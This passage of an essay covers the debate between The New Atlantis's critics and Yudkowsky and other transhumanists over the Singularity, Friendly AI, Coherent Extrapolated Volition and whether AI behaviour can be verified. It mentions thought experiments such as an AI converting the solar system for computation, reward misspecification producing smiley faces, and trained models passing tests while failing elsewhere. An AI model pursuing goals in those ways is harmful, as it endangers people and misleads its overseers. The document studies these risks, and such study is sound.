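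The comparison goes too far. Totalitarian movements take over the state and use it against their opponents, whereas Anissimov was talking about moving abroad to escape it. The same writer noted that a day earlier Anissimov had asked readers to give at least 5% of their income to a network for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) or to find a job through it. The writer approved of that as ordinary interest-group politics. Anissimov's remark about wanting self-improving AIs is also less sinister in context, because Stross had argued that people would not want to build them. One of Stross's readers made the same point more mildly, saying he knew half a dozen people who would build such a machine tomorrow.

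The line about governments is stronger evidence against Anissimov's claim to be cautious. He had a reason for wanting to continue the research. In another post, which Futurismic quoted, he warned that powerful AIs "will have no automatic reason to be friendly to us" and that the likely alternative to building human morality into them was extinction. If less careful people were going to build such machines anyway, a government that shut down only the careful researchers would make things worse. But the less careful could also move to another country. By promising to escape any national ban, Anissimov was defending a freedom that would make the people he feared harder to restrain. In 2009 he had apparently favoured some regulation of enhancement, which is consistent with resisting a shutdown but hard to reconcile with a promise to escape any national ban.

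In a milder follow-up post, he asked Stross and the blogger Alex Knapp, who had joined the argument, to agree on "responsible effort towards beneficial AI", however far away AI might be. Munkittrick, writing for the IEET, enjoyed the "fantastic fulminations" and said he was "not too concerned".

### Possible, but not inevitable

Keiper found many transhumanist predictions implausible and his colleagues did not, but they agreed that people would decide whether a Singularity happened. Schulman quoted Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI pioneer turned critic, who called the myth of technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves believers of responsibility.

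Anissimov came close to the view Weizenbaum was attacking. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009), he called the Singularity "a very likely event" for any intelligent species that survives long enough to enhance its own intelligence. He argued that people can engineer intelligence and that early forms of the necessary technologies already exist. Neither premise shows that people will choose to use these technologies. Humanity could refuse, but that does not mean one researcher can prevent a Singularity by refusing. An effective refusal would require many companies and countries to agree, and Futurisms said little about how to reach such an agreement.

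### Does caution restrain anyone?

Schulman returned to his charge in "Beware Responsible Discourse" in March 2014. The philosopher Rebecca Roache had written on an Oxford ethics blog about using technology to make prison sentences longer or seem longer, for instance by having criminals' uploaded minds serve a thousand years of hard labour. When critics objected, she said that considering the ethics of an idea differs from endorsing it. Schulman agreed that people should discuss dangerous technologies in advance. But he argued in The New Atlantis that such discussions make a path so vivid that "we forget we could yet still take another".

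Roache answered in the comments that she was not a transhumanist and had argued since 2008 for evaluating technologies before they arrive. She also added a note to the original post, *Enhanced punishment*, acknowledging that several people had found it unclear that she did not advocate these punishments. That supports Schulman's complaint about her presentation. Schulman said in the same comment thread that he had no objection to a discussion that was honest about its commitments and fair to competing views. This is a clearer test than the one he applied in 2011, because a writer can pass it without giving anything up.

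An academic version of his argument appeared nine years later. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argued that transhumanists had protected their programme by "inoculation", meaning they admitted its flaws early so that critics had less to attack. Her main subject was effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to wherever they do the most good. She considered it a way to advance transhumanist aims. One of her best pieces of evidence is a 2002 strategy paper in which Hughes advised transhumanists to concentrate on safety and fairness to win more support. The paper shows that at least one leading transhumanist saw a tactical benefit in talking about safety, though he and others may also have been sincerely worried about it.

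Gleiberman's account of Bostrom partly corrects Schulman's. Bostrom argued in 2003 that every second's delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of possible future lives, but that extinction would prevent all of them, so reducing existential risk matters more than speed. In 2015 he said that never developing machine intelligence would be "a huge tragedy". He had thus considered giving up the project and rejected the idea for stated reasons. Those reasons would also justify a very long delay, which is more than Schulman thought the cautious wing would ever allow.

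Schulman had named Yudkowsky as one of the people whose caution would never lead to stopping. That prediction proved wrong in Yudkowsky's case when he called in Time magazine in 2023 for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI models.

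## Can a machine be guaranteed to be friendly?

Schulman's charge of false caution would matter less if the cautious transhumanists had a workable plan. Yudkowsky published a plan in 2001, and in 2009 he challenged the blog's writers to engage with writers like himself. They did so in summer 2011, in two long essays criticising the plan, but they relied on a text that he had already replaced.

### The 2001 proposal

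Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined a machine as friendly if its actions are roughly what people would call friendly, even if it does not copy the human instinct for friendship. Under his working version, volition-based friendliness, the machine fulfils people's requests unless they would hurt someone else. It also avoids causing pain, death or bodily change that people have not consented to, and tries to prevent such harm when it sees any.

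Yudkowsky thought these values were only a small part of the design. The larger part was a "Friendship architecture", a system through which the machine would learn what is friendly, partly by asking its programmers about imagined and real decisions. He suggested that programmers might not need a formal theory of friendly behaviour if the architecture were good enough.

He illustrated the advantage with an imaginary planet where political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A machine that shared their aim could find out which side is safer and choose it, even if its programmers belonged to the wrong party. Yudkowsky imagined a perfect machine that would act rightly even if all its programmers were mistaken about what was right. He presented this as an ideal and warned that real designs would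 involve compromises.

### Who teaches the machine?

*Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, Rubin's 2011 essay in The New Atlantis, begins by questioning whether programmers can teach a machine ethics. They have no special training in ethics, and people disagree about it, so a machine that learned from them would inherit the disagreement. Rubin saw the same problem in *Moral Machines* (2008), in which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen proposed to model machines on human moral development. He argued that such a machine would at best be as confused as an average person, which is too low a standard for something far more powerful than any person.

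He then argued that the architecture cannot replace a list of values. A robot can smile without any of the feelings that make people smile, and Yudkowsky thought friendliness could work the same way. But if only behaviour counts, someone must still define which behaviour is friendly, which Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid.

Rubin overstated Yudkowsky's position that a machine's motives need not be human by treating it as a claim that they do not matter. Keiper and Schulman made this clear in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, their response to Rubin in The New Atlantis, which quotes Yudkowsky as wanting to create "a Friendly will". Rubin's main point still holds, because a machine that learns from examples needs someone to choose and judge them.

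Yudkowsky (2004) had already tried to take that power away from the programmers in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more say than anyone else. He proposed that the machine should work out what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extended this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The machine would act where these wishes agreed and leave options open where they did not. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely.

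This approach deals better with the programmers' authority than with disagreement among people. Some disputes would disappear if everyone knew the facts, as on the planet with the two driving parties, but others might not. Yudkowsky conceded that 80% of humanity might have extrapolated wishes that would exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the machine, because that would impose his own morality on everyone. To test his reasoning, he asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers building such a machine who sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present beliefs and to include everyone's wishes, so he thought he should do the same.

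Rubin also objected to the libertarianism implicit in the 2001 proposal, which let individuals decide what was good for them. By 2004 Yudkowsky was no longer sure of this approach. He argued that a system based on collective wishes could later switch to individual ones, but not the reverse. One of his readers, a self-described libertarian, had the opposite objection to the newer theory and worried that it could coerce people. Yudkowsky could only reply that someone should check the result before the machine took control.

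Other critics had kept up with the changes. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed the fact that the institute's newer theory no longer relied on undefined words such as "good", but said it left several of his earlier objections unanswered. In 2006 Yudkowsky asked people to redirect any links to *Creating Friendly AI* to a newer chapter. Hibbard (2006) quoted this request in a reply and complained that the newer chapter attacked an idea he had published in 2001 and since replaced. Both New Atlantis essays likewise criticized ideas that Yudkowsky had already replaced.

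### Help that looks like harm

Rubin next considered a machine with better moral judgment than humans have. Its motives would be alien, and nobody could live long enough to check all its reasoning. Some of its decisions would look wrong, as a parent's can to a child, and people would be unable to tell whether the machine had made a mistake or had seen something they had missed. They would be inclined to defer to it because they had built it to decide better than they could.

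Yudkowsky had discussed this problem at length in 2004. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wishes to that person today. The person would readily agree with wishes at a short distance but find those at a long distance incomprehensible. He suggested that incomprehensible wishes should have much more power to forbid than to command. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons we could not grasp, the machine might stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not make anyone eat them. Within two days he decided that this rule might not belong in the first version of the system.

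Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project. But he was certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. A horrified judge would have to decide whether he or the machine was wrong, and Yudkowsky did not expect to get every such question right himself. This was the same difficulty Rubin later described, and Yudkowsky had no solution to it either.

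### The robots in *R.U.R.*

Rubin based the rest of his essay on *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory sells artificial workers, made of living matter, who eventually exterminate humanity. Rubin found five ideas of a good robot in it. For the factory, a good robot is a worker that obeys without pay or complaint. For its director, Domin, it is one that helps free humanity from work, so that people can "live only to perfect themselves". Busman, the bookkeeper, cares whether robots sell. Helena, a visitor who later marries Domin, wants robots and humans to treat each other as equals. Alquist, the last human survivor, finds hope in two robots who love each other, each of whom asks to be dissected so that the other can live.

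According to The New Atlantis, the humans cause the disaster by pursuing these aims without thinking them through. The designers leave out the ability to feel pain, and the robots then damage their own bodies, so the company's physiologist works on restoring pain. Helena persuades him to make several hundred robots more human, hoping they will hate people less, and one of them starts the rebellion. Meanwhile, people who no longer need to work have stopped having children, so humanity would have died out even if the robots had stayed obedient.

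A play cannot show how real machines would behave, and Rubin acknowledged that reality might turn out much better. But his main conclusion does not depend on machines rebelling. He called the moral machine "a safe slave" and argued that slavery corrupts the masters, especially once they depend on their slaves so heavily that they are masters only in name. The comparison is doubtful, since much of the corruption comes from being cruel to people who suffer, and a machine might not suffer. Depending on a machine could still weaken people, though, even if the machine felt nothing.

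Yudkowsky also worried about dependence. He cited *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from harm but take away their liberty, as an outcome to avoid. In 2004 he imagined a machine that set a few background rules, simple enough for everyone to learn, and otherwise left people to run their own lives and develop their own philosophies. People would remain free to do difficult things for themselves, but nothing would ensure that they did. Rubin feared they would keep finding more work to hand over.

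### The babysitter and the gunman

Keiper and Schulman tested the 2001 definition on particular cases. In one, a couple leave their children with a robot babysitter, and a child asks for ice cream. The robot should do what people ask, and eating ice cream causes no involuntary pain, death, bodily change or intrusion, so it seems the robot should serve it. But a robot that understands nutrition would know the risks of fat and sugar, and also of giving a child too little fat. The child might not have eaten dinner, or might be very sad. If the child started eating without permission, the robot would have to decide whether to intervene and how much force to use. Keiper and Schulman concluded in The New Atlantis that the robot would first have to settle questions in medicine, psychology, parenting and law. They thought climbing a tree was a harder case, because physical risks may be good for children.

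Many of these questions are factual, and human babysitters manage without settling them. Keiper and Schulman also required the robot to guarantee the child's wellbeing, which is not part of the definition they quoted. The definition would be easy to apply if an adult asked for the ice cream. This case is harder because a young child's request carries less weight and the parents' wishes matter too. Yudkowsky had recognised this by 2004. He treated parents and children as an exception to the rule that a helper should accept a refusal, and feared that a machine that followed only an infant's wishes might stop the infant from developing into an ordinary human being. But he did not say how much a child's request should count, leaving that to be determined by humanity's extrapolated wishes.

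The role of consent also weakens Keiper and Schulman's claim that Yudkowsky's definition is "almost identical" to the first two of Asimov's laws. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm, and the second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Taken literally, the first law would require a robot to stop an adult from smoking, whereas Yudkowsky's machine would allow it because the harm is voluntary.

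In Keiper and Schulman's second case, an armed robot sees one person about to shoot another and can prevent it only by shooting the gunman. The robot must either cause an involuntary death or fail to prevent one. The right choice may change if the gunman is a police officer or if the intended victim is about to kill others. Even with better predictions, the robot would still need a way to compare the outcomes.

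Keiper and Schulman wrongly accused Yudkowsky of treating such harms as absolute wrongs. In 2001 he allowed that extenuating circumstances might justify a machine in killing someone. But neither the definition they quoted nor his 2004 theory provides a way to weigh one life against another. Under that theory, a young AI that cannot tell what people want asks a programmer or shuts down. That is sensible when there is time to wait, but in this case shutting down would mean letting the victim die.

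Keiper and Schulman went too far in arguing that to guarantee ethical behaviour, people would first have to "solve all of ethics", and probably the rest of philosophy. A designer could rule out some terrible acts without knowing how to rank all the good ones, and Yudkowsky's 2004 method was meant to work without a finished moral theory. It still needed answers to some moral questions at the start, such as whose wishes to include and how to combine them. Yudkowsky proposed to begin with all living humans and let them decide later whether to add chimpanzees, though he admitted that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision".

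### Longings and indifference

Keiper and Schulman also argued that a machine cannot understand human longings unless it has longings of its own. They quoted the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that things in the world become goals because of needs and feelings such as hunger and fear. They concluded that a being without longings very like ours "cannot be our friend".

This may be true of friendship, but Yudkowsky (2006) capitalised "Friendly" to distinguish his technical term from the ordinary word. A machine could reliably help people without being anyone's friend. The claim about understanding is more serious, because a machine that misunderstands what people want may give them something else. In 2004 he had thought a project could test for this. If the machine could not predict human moral judgments, he expected the attempt to fail early and harmlessly, but that would happen only if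 the designers had built the machine to recognise its own failures.

Keiper and Schulman misread Yudkowsky when they wrote that the advanced machines he envisioned would be "utterly unconcerned with either wiping out or reforming" human beings. He had warned that unconcerned machines could be deadly even without any ill will towards people. In 2001 he described an objection in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. He agreed that this would be unfriendly and argued that a machine would have to understand why. In 2004 he gave the example of an AI that people train to make humans smile and that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

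They qualified their account with "the idea seems to be", but also wrote that Friendly AI theorists consider robots just as likely to be benevolent as malevolent. Yudkowsky thought that wiping out humanity was a much easier problem than building a friendly machine. Rubin read him more carefully and noted that a machine without human resentment might still destroy us. The mistake matters because it leaves out Yudkowsky's main reason for the project. If powerful machines left people alone, there would be much less need to make them friendly.

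Yudkowsky, Anissimov and the Singularity Institute do not seem to have replied to the essays. No comment on the blog post presenting the New Atlantis essays defended Friendly AI. One reader noted that Thomas Hobbes had described the state as an artificial person, and that nobody has worked out how to keep governments friendly either. Another complained that Yudkowsky described problems well but never offered specific approaches to them. The complaint is partly fair, since Yudkowsky himself said that the 2004 paper explained what he wanted and not how to build it.

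### Can anyone guarantee what software will do?

Schulman made a more general technical argument in his post about Anissimov's infected server. He had studied software verification, and he wrote in The New Atlantis that anyone who understood the basics would laugh at the idea of guaranteeing how highly complex software will behave. He argued that friendliness is an especially complicated behaviour, and that people could not even keep malware off servers running simple blogs. The post presenting the two essays went further and called a sentient, autonomous machine with guaranteed friendliness "a technical impossibility".

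Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He accepted that no general method can predict what every possible program will do, but engineers can avoid this problem by choosing designs they understand. To check a chip with 155 million transistors, they guide a program through a mathematical proof that the chip works, and a simpler program verifies each step. A person reading a proof of ten billion steps would probably miss an error, but the simpler program can check every step reliably.

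He suggested that an AI might use similar proofs to keep its goals stable while rewriting its own code. It could change its goals but would have no reason to, just as he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder. He did not work out the method in detail. He wanted to show that people should study the problem closely before calling it impossible.

Engineers had already done something similar with software when Schulman wrote. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof shows that engineers can rule out some kinds of failure, which weakens Schulman's general claim. But it took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, so it does not show that the same is possible for a program as complex as an AI.

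Such guarantees are narrow, however. The seL4 proof rules out some memory errors that attackers often exploit, if the hardware works as the proof assumes. Engineers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody has defined friendliness as exactly. The 2006 chapter distinguishes technical failure, where code does not do what its programmers think it does, from philosophical failure, where they have built the wrong thing. A proof can prevent only the first kind. Schulman's conclusion about friendliness may still be right, but the argument he and Keiper made about values supports it better.

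### Training a model to behave well

Developers of today's language models train them and then test how they behave, rather than proving that they have good values. This approach is closer to the learning that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 than to his later hope for proofs. In one common method, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

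Models trained this way can respond acceptably to many requests that nobody wrote a rule for, and their developers didn't have to solve ethics first. This weakens Rubin's claim that moral learning is "adrift" without a settled list of friendly acts. But developers still choose who judges the answers and what instructions the judges follow, so Rubin was right that someone has to supply the moral content.

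His doubts about judging a machine by its behaviour apply here too. A system can do well on the examples its developers use to train and test it but fail on others, a familiar problem in machine learning. Developers who look only at test scores may therefore think a system is safer than it is.

Current practice therefore supports the critics' doubts about guaranteeing friendliness more than their doubts about learning. Training can make a model behave much better, but developers cannot yet rely on the improvement to hold in situations they have not tested.
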